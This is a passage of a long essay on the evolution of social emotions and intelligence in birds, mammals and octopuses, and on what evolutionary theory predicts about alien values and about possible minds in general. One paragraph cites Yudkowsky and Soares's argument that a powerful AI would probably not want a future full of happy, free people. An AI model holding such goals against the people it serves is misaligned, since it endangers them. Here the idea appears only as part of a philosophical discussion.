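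*Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium* (Hecker, Kempynck and colleagues, 2025) found more similarity between bird and mammalian brains. It used deep learning to compare the stretches of DNA that switch genes on and off. In one part of the bird pallium, the switches in excitatory neurons resembled those in the deep layers of the mammalian neocortex. These neurons may have a common origin, but similar gene activity does not prove it. Zaremba and colleagues found that neurons starting out in two different parts of the bird pallium become more alike late in development.

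Rueda-Alaña and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out shared inheritance. The common ancestor might have had the circuit, and its descendants might have kept it while changing how it develops. The gecko evidence is mixed, because one of its two circuits forms like the mouse's and the other like the chick's. The team considers separate evolution more likely, partly because nobody has found such a circuit in amphibians.

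These studies looked at chickens and mice rather than crows and apes, and mostly at circuits for the senses. But there is other evidence that crows and apes became highly intelligent separately. Geckos and mice also descend from the last common ancestor of crows and apes, and they have nothing like an ape's intelligence, so that ancestor probably didn't have it either. The new evidence suggests that much of the brain circuitry behind that intelligence also evolved separately.

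### Older systems behind bonding and fear

Much of the machinery for emotion is far older. In *Wolf–Dog–Human*, the biologist Kurt Kotrschal (2023) describes a "social behaviour network" of seven clusters of neurons, mainly in the brainstem and the diencephalon, which includes the hypothalamus. The network controls instinctive social and sexual behaviour and has stayed essentially the same for 450 million years. People therefore share it with sturgeons and newts, although Kotrschal adds that this does not mean people have the same instincts as newts.

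Vertebrates also share a stress system, in which the hypothalamus triggers the release of hormones such as cortisol. Oxytocin can counteract this system and calm an animal in friendly company. Kotrschal dates oxytocin and the related hormone vasopressin to about 600 million years ago, when they mainly kept the body's internal conditions stable. On this account, they became more important in reproduction and social life only a few hundred million years ago, in the ancestors of mammals, birds and reptiles.

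Experiments connect oxytocin with some of the behaviour that crows and apes share. *Understanding social attachment as a window into the neural basis of prosocial behavior* (Berendzen, 2023) reviews work on prairie voles, which console stressed companions. When researchers blocked oxytocin receptors in the voles' anterior cingulate cortex, the voles stopped consoling. In marmosets, a drug that blocks these receptors stopped partners from sharing food.

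But having oxytocin is not enough to make an animal form attachments. Mammals generally have it, yet Berendzen reports that only 3–5% of mammal species form lasting, selective bonds. Prairie voles have more oxytocin receptors in several brain regions than related non-monogamous species. This suggests that bonding could evolve repeatedly because a lineage would only need to change where its brain responds to a hormone it already has.

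The vole experiment also shows that consolation depends partly on a more recently evolved structure, the anterior cingulate, which is part of the cortex. Birds have no cortex of the mammalian kind, so if ravens console for similar reasons, they may use the same family of hormones but a partly different circuit.

### Fear that spreads between zebrafish

Fish and mammals separated long before birds and mammals did, so comparing fish with mammals can help show how old a response is. Zebrafish that watch others in distress normally start to behave the same way. In *Evolutionarily conserved role of oxytocin in social fear contagion in zebrafish*, Akinrinade, Kareklas and colleagues (2023) tested mutant fish with defects in oxytocin or its receptor and found that oxytocin was both necessary and sufficient for this response.

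The brain regions involved in emotional contagion in zebrafish, including the striatum and the lateral septum, share an evolutionary origin with those involved in rodents. In zebrafish, neurons that produce oxytocin connect directly to these regions. The simplest explanation is that the common ancestor of fish and mammals already had some version of this system. Birds also descend from that ancestor, so emotional contagion in ravens and apes would not need separate origins. It would have existed long before either lineage became intelligent.

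Catching fear from others has an obvious benefit that selection could preserve. The ecologist Carl Safina told the Associated Press (2023) that it helps an animal survive if any member of its group spots a predator.

However, the zebrafish may have copied the behaviour without sharing the feeling. *Emotions spread like contagious diseases* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that a change in the observer's behaviour is not enough to prove emotional contagion, because the observer's emotion must change too. The shared hormone and brain regions make it more plausible that something like fear is spreading, but they don't show what a fish feels.

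Oxytocin does not always make animals friendlier. *Social isolation modulates appetite and avoidance behavior via a common oxytocinergic circuit*, a study of young zebrafish, concludes that oxytocin's effects in this species "may not necessarily be prosocial". It cites an experiment in which zebrafish without a working oxytocin receptor developed more social behaviour, and suggests that the hormone's role may have changed during evolution. According to Berendzen, oxytocin can make people favour their own group more and may contribute to conflict with others.

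The neuroscientist Hans Hofmann compared oxytocin to a thermostat that sets what matters socially in a given situation, such as a reason to flee or to court. If this is right, birds and mammals inherited a system that makes other animals matter to them. Whether an animal responds with care, fear or hostility depends on how selection and experience have adjusted that system.

### Octopuses given MDMA

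The common ancestor of octopuses and vertebrates is much older still, and was probably a small, worm-like animal. A social response that both lineages inherited from it would therefore be extremely old. In *A Conserved Role for Serotonergic Neurotransmission in Mediating Social Behavior in Octopus*, Edsinger and Dölen (2018) looked for such a response using MDMA (ecstasy). The drug makes people more sociable and acts largely through serotonin, a signalling chemical that vertebrates and invertebrates share.

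The researchers put each octopus in the middle of a tank with three connected chambers. One side chamber held an object and the other held a male octopus inside a perforated plastic container. Four octopuses explored the tank before and after receiving the drug. After the drug, they spent longer in the male's chamber and made extensive contact using the undersides of their bodies.

In Neuroscience News' *Octopuses Given Ecstasy Reveal Genetic Link to Evolution of Social Behaviors in Humans*, Dölen points out that octopuses suspend their hostility to mate and resume it afterwards. Dölen reasons that they must therefore have some way of tolerating company, which MDMA might switch on at other times.

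Amodio, Fiorito and colleagues (2019) raised serious objections in a commentary on the experiment. Edsinger and Dölen had no control group that received a placebo between the two trials, so something other than the drug could have caused the change. Three of the four octopuses had been in an earlier experiment with the same tank and the same male, so they might have learned that a caged octopus could not hurt them. Or the octopuses might have lost interest in him on the first day and regained it overnight.

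Amodio and colleagues also noticed that these three octopuses had identical times in two supposedly separate trials. Edsinger and Dölen confirmed that they had used one set of measurements twice, as the second trial of the earlier experiment and as the baseline for the drug experiment, which the published paper did not mention. The change in how the octopuses touched the container is weak evidence too, because octopuses also use their undersides to explore objects, such as when they forage or play.

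The experiment is therefore weak evidence that MDMA makes octopuses sociable, and Dölen called the results preliminary. Even if a larger study with a placebo group found the same effect, the drug might only be making octopuses less wary. Researchers could check this by testing whether octopuses given the drug also move closer to something threatening that is not an octopus.

If the result holds up, octopuses have an old chemical system for social behavior that they mostly don't use, because they are solitary. A shared chemical system would then be poor evidence of what an animal wants, since a lineage can keep one for hundreds of millions of years and rarely use it to seek company.

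### Whether similar behaviour is the same trait

Asking whether consolation evolved twice means assuming that ravens and chimpanzees are doing the same thing when they console. Barton and Barrett reject this kind of assumption in general, including when researchers compare octopuses with vertebrates. They add that complicated behaviour need not come from a complicated mechanism.

To show how much thinking depends on the body, Barton and Barrett describe a classic test of whether babies understand that hidden objects still exist. Babies who fail it can pass if researchers put weights on their arms or stand them up instead of sitting them down. These changes should make no difference if the test simply measured an idea stored in the brain. They also cite an experiment with three primate species, whose responses to sleight-of-hand tricks depended partly on whether they had opposable thumbs.

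Barton and Barrett accept that convergence happens. Vertebrates, cephalopods and arthropods separately evolved complex, centralised brains, and all three groups include animals that move in complex ways. But they expect the mechanisms behind similar behaviour to differ, and they want researchers to establish a trait's evolutionary history before calling it convergent.

The pallium studies partly support them, since birds and mammals build their circuits from different excitatory neurons, but the circuits have the same three-step layout. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues also simulated networks that grew on the chick's and the mouse's schedules, and both produced similar spontaneous activity. The researchers suggest that only a limited range of designs works efficiently. If so, wiring has converged as well as behaviour, although this would not show that a crow reasons like an ape.

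Barton and Barrett write mainly about cognition, but their argument applies to emotion too. A raven that sits beside the victim of a fight and a chimpanzee that embraces one may have different motives. But for basic emotions, researchers have found shared hormones and brain regions with a traceable history, which is some of the evidence Barton and Barrett ask for. Their critique therefore weakens the claim that crows and apes evolved the same kind of intelligence more than the claim that they share some emotional mechanisms.

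### What crows and apes inherited

Lasting bonds between adults have probably evolved more than once. Few mammals form them, so the common ancestor of crows and apes may not have. But it very likely had the hormones, stress response and social behaviour network from which such bonds could evolve. Bonds in crows and apes would then resemble the wings of bats and birds, which evolved separately from the same inherited forelimb.

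Intelligence also evolved from inherited parts, such as the inhibitory neurons, but in birds and mammals it seems to be more convergent than feelings are, with more of its machinery new in each lineage. Kotrschal notes that the mammalian prefrontal cortex and the nidopallium caudolaterale, a region of the bird pallium, do nearly the same job, although they evolved separately and have very different structures.

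This weakens the case that intelligence tends to bring social emotions with it. Crows and apes both started with mechanisms that selection could easily adapt for bonding, whether or not they became intelligent, so they are not two separate tests of that idea. An intelligent lineage without those mechanisms might manage its relationships in some other way.

Consolation is harder to classify as inherited or separately evolved, because in voles it depends on both oxytocin, which is an old hormone, and part of the cortex. If researchers blocked the bird version of oxytocin in ravens, and the ravens stopped consoling others but still behaved socially in other ways, that would suggest that ravens and voles share at least the chemistry of consolation. Mapping where the hormone acts in ravens' brains could then help show whether they inherited the circuit too or evolved their own.

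## Predictions and thought experiments about intelligent aliens

Crows, apes and octopuses all descend from a common ancestor, so nobody can completely rule out inheritance as the reason for a drive they share. Intelligent aliens would presumably share no ancestor with life on Earth, so if they were curious, jealous of rivals and fond of their companions, inheritance could not explain the resemblance. But nobody has found any, so predictions about them have to come from evolutionary theory or from what has happened on Earth alone. Philosophers and novelists have also invented species to show what evolution might allow.

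### Darwin's bees

In *The Descent of Man*, Darwin used an invented species in this way long before anyone searched for aliens. He argued that any animal with strong social instincts, including affection between parents and young, "would inevitably acquire a moral sense or conscience" once its intellect was nearly as developed as a human's.

Darwin's argument starts with animals that enjoy company, feel some sympathy and help one another. He supposes that one of them becomes intelligent enough to keep remembering what it has done. Hunger is strong for a while but hard to recall vividly after a meal, whereas the social instinct is always present. An animal that snatched food from a companion will therefore look back once it is no longer hungry and feel that it gave in to the wrong impulse. Once the animals have language, they can also tell one another how they want everyone to behave. Sympathy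 makes them care about each other's wishes, and habit then strengthens the whole pattern.

Darwin added that such an animal need not have a human sense of right and wrong. He wrote that if people grew up under the same conditions as hive-bees, unmarried women would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers", and mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters. Worker bees do kill drones, and queens kill young queens. Darwin thought that selection had favoured these killings because they benefited the hive.

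The two claims are compatible because the argument about conscience requires only a mind that remembers and a lasting instinct, of any kind, that sometimes loses to a brief impulse. An intelligent bee whose lasting instinct was to kill its brothers would later regret sparing one out of a passing fondness. A moral sense should therefore appear repeatedly in intelligent social species, with content that depends on their instincts.

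Darwin's argument does not imply that intelligence alone produces morality. An octopus with a human intellect but no social instincts would have no basis for a conscience. Darwin may also have been too confident that social instincts outlast competing desires. Ambition and grudges can last for years, and an animal with a permanent desire for rank might regret being kind.

The writer Frances Power Cobbe objected that the bee example turned social duty upside down, and she feared for human virtue if people came to accept the theory. The Times condemned the theory for undermining the foundations of social order, according to the Darwin Correspondence Project. Darwin replied to Cobbe that the bees' instincts exist for the good of their community. On this view, there is a limit to how far moral content can vary, because duty serves the group in both humans and bees, even though in bees it requires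 killing relatives.

### What selection would do anywhere

Natural selection needs heritable variation that affects reproductive success. It doesn't depend on DNA, carbon or a particular kind of planet. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Extraterrestrial Life May Not Seem Entirely Alien*, the zoologist Arik Kershenbaum argues that complex life has to build up from something simple, which can happen only if useful changes persist and harmful ones disappear. Any alien much more complicated than a self-copying molecule should therefore be a product of selection, unless another product of selection designed it.

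This is probably the safest prediction about aliens. It also gives some reason to expect them to have drives, because alien animals, like animals on Earth, could not sense their own fitness.

Complex aliens should also have some mechanism that aligns the evolutionary interests of their parts. The largest jumps in complexity on Earth came when things that had reproduced separately began to reproduce only together, as when single cells formed bodies. Selection normally favours each part at the others' expense, so these unions need something to prevent conflict. A human body starts as one cell, so its cells share nearly all their genes, and a liver cell can pass on those genes only by helping sperm or eggs. This kind of cooperation does not require goodwill between the parts, so it gives no reason to expect friendly aliens.

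Predictions about behaviour rely more on convergent evolution. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined replaying the history of life and getting a different result each time, while Simon Conway Morris has argued that much the same things would evolve again. Kershenbaum takes a position between the two. People have four limbs because a four-finned fish happened to crawl out of the sea, and on another planet the number could be six. Wings are more likely to evolve again, because there are few other ways to travel through air, and on Earth flight evolved separately in insects, birds, bats and pterosaurs.

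Kershenbaum thinks social life will evolve on other planets too, because two animals anywhere can both benefit from cooperating. However, much cooperation on Earth is between relatives, and he accepts that aliens may be related to one another in a completely different way, which would change their social lives.

Todd and Miller, in *The Evolutionary Psychology of Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, look for universals in the more basic tasks of searching for things, avoiding harm and signalling to others. They suggest that evolution reuses the mechanisms for these tasks in abstract thought, so an alien's reasoning might still show traces of how its ancestors looked for food. Indiana University's *Stellar Science* notes that this assumes a biology at least roughly like ours. Searching and avoiding harm seem likely in anything that moves about and can die, but a species that reproduces by splitting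 in two would have no mates to attract with signals.

### Whether technology requires cooperation

The anthropologist Barkow (2014), in *Extraterrestrial Evolutionary Psychology*, points out that any alien species humans can communicate with must have advanced technology. A solitary species, however clever, is very unlikely to accumulate the knowledge for this, so the species must be social, cooperative and able to pass on what it learns. Kershenbaum adds that building a radio telescope means explaining many ideas to many colleagues, which requires something like language.

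Octopuses fit this argument, since each generation has to relearn most things. But the argument is about technology, and intelligent aliens without radios might be common. Technology has evolved in only one of the millions of lineages on Earth, and Universe Today's *Alien Minds Part II* takes this as a sign that it came from a quirk of circumstances rather than a long-term trend. There is stronger evidence that intelligence is convergent, since it arose separately in several lineages.

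There may be exceptions too. An organism that lived for 50,000 years and kept good notes could perhaps work out electronics alone. This sounds far-fetched mainly because animals on Earth have much shorter lives.

Some writers expect much more than cooperation. Kershenbaum thinks that technological aliens probably have art and stories, because the abilities behind them would have evolved to hold groups together long before the species had advanced technology. *Terrestrial and extraterrestrial altruism* suggests that the Golden Rule may be as universally true as the theory of relativity. Engineers need to trust one another's measurements, so some norm of honesty among colleagues seems likely. But that norm need not cover outsiders, and people can also cooperate out of fear, for example of their employer.

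### Hamilton's rule in two invented species

Kershenbaum's reservation about relatedness matters because of a result that the biologist W. D. Hamilton published in 1964. Selection favours helping another individual when

rB > C

Here C is the number of offspring the helper loses by helping, and B is the number of extra offspring the recipient gains. The relatedness r measures how much more likely the recipient is than a random member of the population to carry the helper's genes. It is 0 for a stranger, ½ for a full sibling in humans and 1 for an identical copy. A gene for helping loses copies through the helper in proportion to C and gains copies through the recipient in proportion to rB, so it spreads if rB is larger than C.

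Imagine two alien species. Budders reproduce by splitting off identical copies of themselves and live beside those copies, so r is 1. Nesters hatch in nests of eggs that share a mother but each have a different father, so r is ¼. In both species, an animal that stays alive will have four more offspring on average.

| Act | C | B | rB for Budders | rB for Nesters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing a meal | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 (favoured) | 0.125 (favoured) |
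| Standing guard | 0.4 | 1 | 1 (favoured) | 0.25 (not favoured) |
| Dying to save two companions | 4 | 8 | 8 (favoured) | 2 (not favoured) |

Both species should evolve to share food, but only Budders should stand guard or die for their companions. A Nester would have to save at least five nestmates before selection favoured its death. However, Budders aren't kinder in general. Unless strangers tend to return favours, a Budder that would die for its neighbours might let a Budder from another colony starve, because the r between them is 0.

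Intelligence does not appear in the rule. The same inequality would apply whether Budders were as simple as coral or cleverer than people. Intelligence might change the values in it, for example if a clever animal found a way to stand guard that took less effort or risk. The rule also does not determine what motivates a Budder to help. It might love its neighbours, or it might respond to a smell, as rescuing ants do.

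Knowing who its relatives are can also make an animal less generous to outsiders. Suppose half of a Nester's nestmates were full siblings and the other half were strangers. The average r would still be ¼. A Nester that could not tell them apart should share meals with all of them, while one that could should share only with its siblings, and should guard them too.

The AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares imagine something similar in *Human Values Are Contingent*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their aliens were already good at mathematics when they began living in large groups, and they evolved an exact sense of kinship, so that one neighbour felt like a 50% relative and another like a 12.5% relative. Such aliens might form alliances only with relatives or by explicit agreement, and never develop general fellow feeling. Yudkowsky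 and Soares also mention the old science-fiction idea that aliens related to one another as closely as ants would not need a broad sense of reciprocity.

### Other histories, other values

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, the philosopher Sharon Street (2006) asks what people would believe if they had evolved in the same way as certain familiar animals. She begins with judgements that are common across cultures, such as that people should return favours and do more for their own children than for strangers. The opposite judgements are equally possible in logic. Somebody could think that another person's altruism was a reason to punish them, but ancestors with such attitudes would have left fewer descendants.

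In Street's account, selection shaped tendencies simpler than moral principles, like a bird's pull towards feeding its chicks, and these tendencies influenced what people concluded once they could reflect. If humans had evolved more like lions, a man might feel that the situation called for killing another man's children, and their mother might not hold it against him. If they had evolved more like social insects, they might see their own survival as good only when it was useful to the community.

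Barkow's examples depend on other features of a species' past. A species whose intelligence evolved through a long struggle with a rival intelligent species, in which each killed off the other's weaker members, might feel automatic hostility towards any other intelligent beings, and its search for extraterrestrial life could be a search for enemies. In another of his species, the young hatch alone, as frogs do, and begin to learn from adults only later. Nobody knows which children are theirs, so nobody can leave them wealth or rank, and nothing like a feudal aristocracy could develop. Barkow concludes that humans should be very careful about what they broadcast, and suggests abstract art as the safest message.

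Selection could produce each of these strange species for ordinary reasons. A lioness that loses her cubs is soon ready to mate again, so even infanticide helps the male reproduce. Street's argument therefore supports a wide variety of values, much as Darwin's did, but within limits, since an animal that saw danger as a reason to approach would not survive long anywhere.

Yudkowsky's science-fiction story *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)* is a thought experiment about how far those limits extend. A human crew meets a species that eats nearly all its own children, who are old enough to talk and to beg for their lives. In the story's evolutionary explanation, the aliens' ancestors had hundreds of young at a time. When they were about as clever as chimpanzees, they took up farming and began to raise their young together in pens. There was never enough food, so the tribe did better if it thinned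 out the young early, but each parent did better by keeping as many of its own in the pen as possible.

The tribe solved this problem by punishing merciful parents as traitors, along with anyone who failed to punish them. The emotions that evolved to support the killing later became the basis of honour, friendship and loyalty, so the aliens' word for "good" means eating children. By the time the crew meets them, they have the technology to limit births instead, but they don't want to. They love their children and regard overcoming that love as the noblest thing a parent can do.

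A story can't show that such a species exists, and this one depends on punishment staying effective for a very long time, since any parent who secretly spared a child would gain. But each step is plausible on its own, and the result is an intelligent, cooperative and even peaceful species with a horrifying moral code. In the aliens' own science fiction, nearly all visitors from other worlds eat their children too, and wise elders explain that no species could evolve cooperation any other way. Humans who argue from their own history that intelligent beings must love their children as people do would make a similar mistake.

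### Pebbles and nests

*Sorting Pebbles into Correct Heaps* describes another invented species, the Pebblesorters, who care only about making heaps of the correct size, a goal with no obvious connection to survival. They can't explain what makes a size correct, but the heaps they settle on all contain a prime number of pebbles. They once admired heaps of 91, which is 7 × 13, but later rejected them. Two countries fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1,957, and the war ended when a philosopher placed a heap of 103 beside a heap of 19 (19 × 103 = 1,957).

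The Pebblesorters are sure that a sufficiently intelligent machine would make correct heaps. Their societies have agreed on larger and larger heaps as they became better educated. Their closest animal relatives manage only heaps of two or three, with an occasional mistaken nine, and fish make none. A biologist comparing species on their planet would correctly find that intelligence correlates with sorting pebbles, but this would not show that a mind from elsewhere would care about pebbles.

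How such a passion could evolve is less clear. One explanation in the parable is runaway sexual selection, in which a taste in mates and the trait it favours exaggerate each other over generations. That could explain a strong interest in pebbles, since male bowerbirds arrange coloured objects to attract females. It does not easily explain why the Pebblesorters eat and mate only for the sake of sorting. Early Pebblesorters would have had to work out that they needed to eat to keep building heaps, whereas animals normally evolve hunger, which makes them eat without working this out. The parable also leaves open whether somebody made the Pebblesorters, which seems a likelier origin for a mind with a single odd goal.

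Yudkowsky and Soares use a milder version in their book, where intelligent, bird-like aliens care a great deal about the exact number of stones in their nests. They say, as quoted in the online *IABIED misc discussion thread* about the book, that most evolved species probably wouldn't want homes with a large prime number of stones, because "there are just a lot of other ways to be". They compare this to predicting that a lottery ticket won't win, and use the same reasoning to argue that a powerful AI would probably not want a future full of happy, free people.

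Readers in the discussion object that a large number of possibilities does not make each one unlikely, because the processes that produce minds do not give every possibility the same chance. This is a good objection for evolved aliens. A liking for nourishing food is only one of countless possible likings, yet almost every animal on Earth has some version of it. The number of possibilities is a better reason to think a goal unlikely when selection would not favour that goal, as with a liking for prime numbers of stones. Whether selection favours concern for strangers is disputed even in humans.

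### Whether reasoning would change alien values

Evolved tendencies are only the starting point for an alien civilisation's values, because a civilisation old enough to build telescopes has also had a long time to argue about how to live.

The philosopher Henry Sidgwick raised this point about Darwin's bees, whose killings he took to be a way of limiting population: "A superior bee, we may feel sure, would aspire to a milder solution". Darwin replied that many human societies had limited their numbers by killing baby girls, so he doubted that the solution would be milder. Contraception has since given humans a milder solution, which is some support for Sidgwick. But people wanted one because they already disliked killing babies, and the baby-eating aliens, who have the same option, refuse it.

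Peter Singer, another philosopher, has argued that reasoning tends to make people care about a wider group. People who have to justify their conduct to others must offer reasons that others can accept, and "because it benefits me" is not one. A consistent thinker who accepts that the interests of everyone in the tribe count will find it hard to say why the interests of outsiders don't. The same could happen in any species whose members justify their conduct to each other. It would affect Nesters more than Budders, because a Budder's companions are copies of itself and may need little persuading.

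Street's view of reflection suggests a limit to this process. When people examine one of their values, they judge it by others that they leave in place for the moment, so they never reason from outside their values. The Pebblesorters' philosophers, for example, make real progress, but only on which heaps are correct. Similarly, Singer's argument has force for people who already care about impartial justification, and a species without that concern might see no inconsistency in limiting its concern to its own group.

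The outlook would be different if there were moral truths that any intelligent being could discover, as it could discover the primes. Street argues mainly against this kind of moral realism, the view that some things are good or bad regardless of anyone's attitudes. If natural selection shaped human values without regard to such truths, a match between the two would be an extraordinary coincidence. Realists could answer that selection favoured ancestors who grasped the truth. Street thinks it is simpler to suppose that caring about their children helped people reproduce because it led them to look after those children, whether or not any moral truth required it.

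*Tracking the Moral Truth* replies that individual organisms could have evolved an ability to track moral truth even if selection does not track it. If so, aliens might have this ability too. The philosopher David Copp's reply, as described in *Street's Evolutionary Debunking Argument*, grounds moral truths in humanity's social circumstances. Creatures with a different social life might therefore have different moral truths, which leaves less hope of agreement with aliens. Even aliens who discovered a moral truth might not care about it, just as people who understand evolution don't set out to have as many descendants as possible.

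### Culture and expansion

Ideas also spread for reasons other than good arguments. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of Christian universalism, the belief that God made all people and that they are equal in heaven, which played a part in ending most slavery. Missionaries also acted on this belief by converting people abroad, through persuasion or force, which helped the religion spread. A creed open to everyone has more potential converts than one for a single tribe, so cultural selection might favour universal creeds on other planets. But a universal creed need not be kind, since it could include a duty to make all intelligent beings eat their children.

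Yudkowsky and Soares say they would be "saddened, not shocked" if only about 1% of alien species cared about outsiders like humans. The 1% figure is a guess meant to illustrate their attitude.

Culture could also alter what a species inherits. Barkow imagines an ancient society that lets only conformists breed. After enough generations, its members would learn the rules almost automatically and find disobedience unthinkable. They would need no police, but they might cope badly if their environment changed. A society that could edit genes would make such changes faster, and its evolutionary past would then be a poor guide to its drives.

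Selection might also act between civilisations. In the *Robin Hanson* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Hanson, an economist, describes a universe that starts out empty. Primitive civilisations appear, and some of them begin to expand and continue for a few billion years until they meet. If this is right, most of the aliens that anyone meets will come from expanding civilisations, even if most civilisations stay at home. Their values would lead to expansion, but so would many different values, including those of missionaries, conquerors and Pebblesorters in search of more pebbles.

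Selection would keep shaping these values only if colonies differed from one another, passed on their differences and spread at different rates. A civilisation that fixed its values before it began to colonise would spread them unchanged, however odd they were.

*Alien Axiology*, an essay posted on a forum, argues that fear of stronger neighbours would make expanding civilisations behave well. However powerful a species is, a more powerful one may exist, so it should not set an example of crushing the weak. This is a reason for restraint only if the stronger species would find out and act on what it learned. Even a species with no concern for others could accept this reason. The essay also predicts that most highly intelligent aliens will be humanoid, which is harder to believe because octopuses are capable animals with no bones.

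Humans may have a practical reason to estimate the values of aliens they will never meet. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, builds on Douglas Hofstadter's idea of superrationality. When two players in a prisoner's dilemma reason in much the same way, each is more likely to cooperate if the other does, even though neither can influence the other. Modern physics suggests that the universe may be large enough to contain many distant civilisations, some of whose members reason like this. Oesterheld argues that those beings are more likely to take human values into account if humans take theirs into account.

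To act on this, people would need some idea of what those beings want, and evolutionary theory is not much help. It is best at predicting local concerns, such as food, safety and relatives, but a distant alien that cares only about such things has nothing to gain from what humans do. The exchange matters only to beings that care about what happens far away, and that concern probably comes more from reflection and culture, which are much harder to predict.

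### Predictions from theory and predictions from Earth

Some of these predictions follow from how selection works, while others generalise from what happened on one planet, and sometimes in one species.

| Prediction about aliens | Main support | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Complex ones evolved by natural selection | Theory | Somebody designed them |
| They want things they can sense, not fitness itself | Theory | They foresee the effects of their actions unusually well |
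| They help others when rB > C | Theory | They may rarely meet relatives, so r is close to 0 |
| Technological ones share knowledge | Reasoning about technology, and one example | One very long-lived individual could work alone |
| Intelligence evolves in several lineages | Earth | Those lineages may share some rare advantage |
| Parents care about their young | Earth, in many lineages | The young may hatch and grow up alone |
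| They have art and stories | Earth, almost entirely humans | Their groups may hold together in other ways |
| Their concern extends to strangers | Earth, mainly humans | They may recognise relatives too well |

The theoretical predictions are more reliable partly because they leave so much unspecified. Hamilton's rule can predict what Budders and Nesters would do, but not whether either is common. Predictions based on life on Earth are more specific, but nobody knows how typical Earth is. Wings are a fairly safe generalisation because physics explains why they evolved repeatedly. Concern for strangers has no comparable explanation, and crows and apes may treat their companions in similar ways partly because of hormones that both inherited from a common ancestor.

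Finding real aliens would settle some of this. If a dozen intelligent species from different planets were all fond of their companions, Budders and Nesters would seem less typical, though the affection might still come from selection rather than intelligence.

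## Whether evolved minds are a biased sample of possible minds

A dozen intelligent species from a dozen planets would all be products of natural selection, like the animals on Earth. Evolved minds might therefore be a biased sample of possible minds.

A sample is biased when a thing's chance of getting into it depends on the feature under study. A net with holes five centimetres wide lets small fish escape, so the catch is a poor guide to the size of the fish in the lake. Here the lake represents the set of all minds that could exist. The philosopher Aaron Sloman set out the task of describing this set in a 1984 essay, *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds*. *The Space of Possible Minds* (Shanahan, 2018) includes in it Earth's animals, extraterrestrials, creatures that could have evolved but never did, and every kind of AI that people might build.

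Sloman also proposed mapping a second space, that of the sets of requirements a mind might have to meet. Evolved minds have met only some of these requirements, and have repeatedly met much the same ones.

### Filters that evolved minds have passed

| Filter | Minds that get through | Drives it over-represents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-maintenance | Those that keep a body alive | Hunger, thirst, fear, avoidance of pain |
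| Reproduction | Those that leave descendants | Sexual desire, jealousy over mates |
| Competition | Those that hold their own against rivals | Rivalry, desire for rank and territory |
| Cheap tissue | Those whose brains repay the energy they use | Liking for rich food, dislike of wasted effort, probably curiosity |
| Gradual construction | Those that ancestors could reach by small, useful steps | Old drives that have outlived their use, such as a strong taste for sugar |
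| Parental care (in many vertebrates) | Those that keep helpless young alive | Attachment, sympathy |

Most machines have never had to pass the first filter. Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Cognition spaces*, point out that an organism continues to exist only through its own activity, whereas people can copy, pause or restart an artificial system without any loss to it. They define a system's agency as

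𝒜 = |∂J/∂π|

Here π is the system's policy, the way it chooses actions, and J is its expected distance from breakdown, summed over a period of time. Agency is high if a change in behaviour makes a large difference to survival. A mouse has high agency because it soon dies if it stops looking for food. A chess program with backups on several computers survives however badly it plays, so its agency is close to zero.

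Selection for brains that need little tissue favours shortcuts. Brains use a lot of energy, and Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, add that intelligence can delay maturity, a serious drawback for an animal that will probably die young. Curiosity may be one of these shortcuts, since it can substitute for better reasoning, as it did in the worm maze.

Yudkowsky's *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* (2008) uses ATP synthase as an example of gradual construction. This rotating molecular machine, found in animals, plants and bacteria, has hardly changed in two billion years. Once many genes depend on one gene, a mutation in it tends to break everything that relies on it. Old drives may persist for a similar reason, if newer ones depend on the same brain circuits. Selection can't discard a design and start again, as an engineer could.

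### How a filter can create a correlation

A filter can make a drive common, and it can also make the drive seem correlated with intelligence when the two are unrelated in the wider set of possible minds, as an example with invented numbers shows.

Imagine 4,000 possible species, each either clever or simple, and each either loving its young or not. There are 1,000 species of each combination, so intelligence and parental love are uncorrelated. Suppose a clever brain takes years to grow, and its owner is helpless in the meantime. Of the clever species that love their young, 40% survive, but only 1% of those that don't. Simple species mature within days, and half survive whether or not they love their young.

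The first row of the table gives the number of survivors. The second row is for a world where parental love doubles every species' chances of survival, whether the species is clever or simple. In the third, the drive is fear instead of love, and a species can escape its predators by being either clever or fearful.

| What survival depends on | Clever, with the drive | Clever, without it | Simple, with the drive | Simple, without it | Share with the drive (clever, simple) |
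|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clever young need years of care | 400 | 10 | 500 | 500 | 98%, 50% |
| Care helps all young equally | 200 | 100 | 600 | 300 | 67%, 67% |
| Either wits or fear is enough | 800 | 800 | 800 | 100 | 50%, 89% |

In the first world, a biologist who could study only the survivors would find that nearly all clever species love their young, compared with half of the simple ones. This finding would be true, but it would be no guide to a machine that is fully grown when built. In the second world, love is more common than in the wider set but is not linked to intelligence. In the third, clever species are less fearful than simple ones, so a filter of this kind could also hide a real link between intelligence and fear.

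The general rule concerns the odds of having the drive. If intelligence and the drive are independent in the wider set, the odds among clever survivors are

(s<sub>CD</sub> × s<sub>SN</sub>) / (s<sub>CN</sub> × s<sub>SD</sub>)

times the odds among simple survivors. Each s is a survival rate, with C for clever, S for simple, D for species with the drive and N for species without it. The ratio is 40 in the first world, 1 in the second and 1/8 in the third. A filter therefore creates a correlation only if the drive multiplies the survival of clever species by a different amount from that of simple ones.

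The first world is close to the one the energy model of human brains assumes, where a child can grow a large brain only if others feed her. In that world, the ten clever species without parental love would be the most useful to study, because they would prove that a clever mind can exist without it.

### How few independent cases there are

Earth has more than 60,000 known species of vertebrate, which sounds like a large sample. But related species are partly copies of one another. The adjustment that counts two close relatives as about 1.05 species extends to larger groups. If every pair among n species has the same correlation ρ in some drive, they are worth

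n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent species. With a correlation of 0.5, 60,000 vertebrates count as two. With a correlation of 0.1 they count as just under ten. However many species there are, the total can't exceed 1/ρ.

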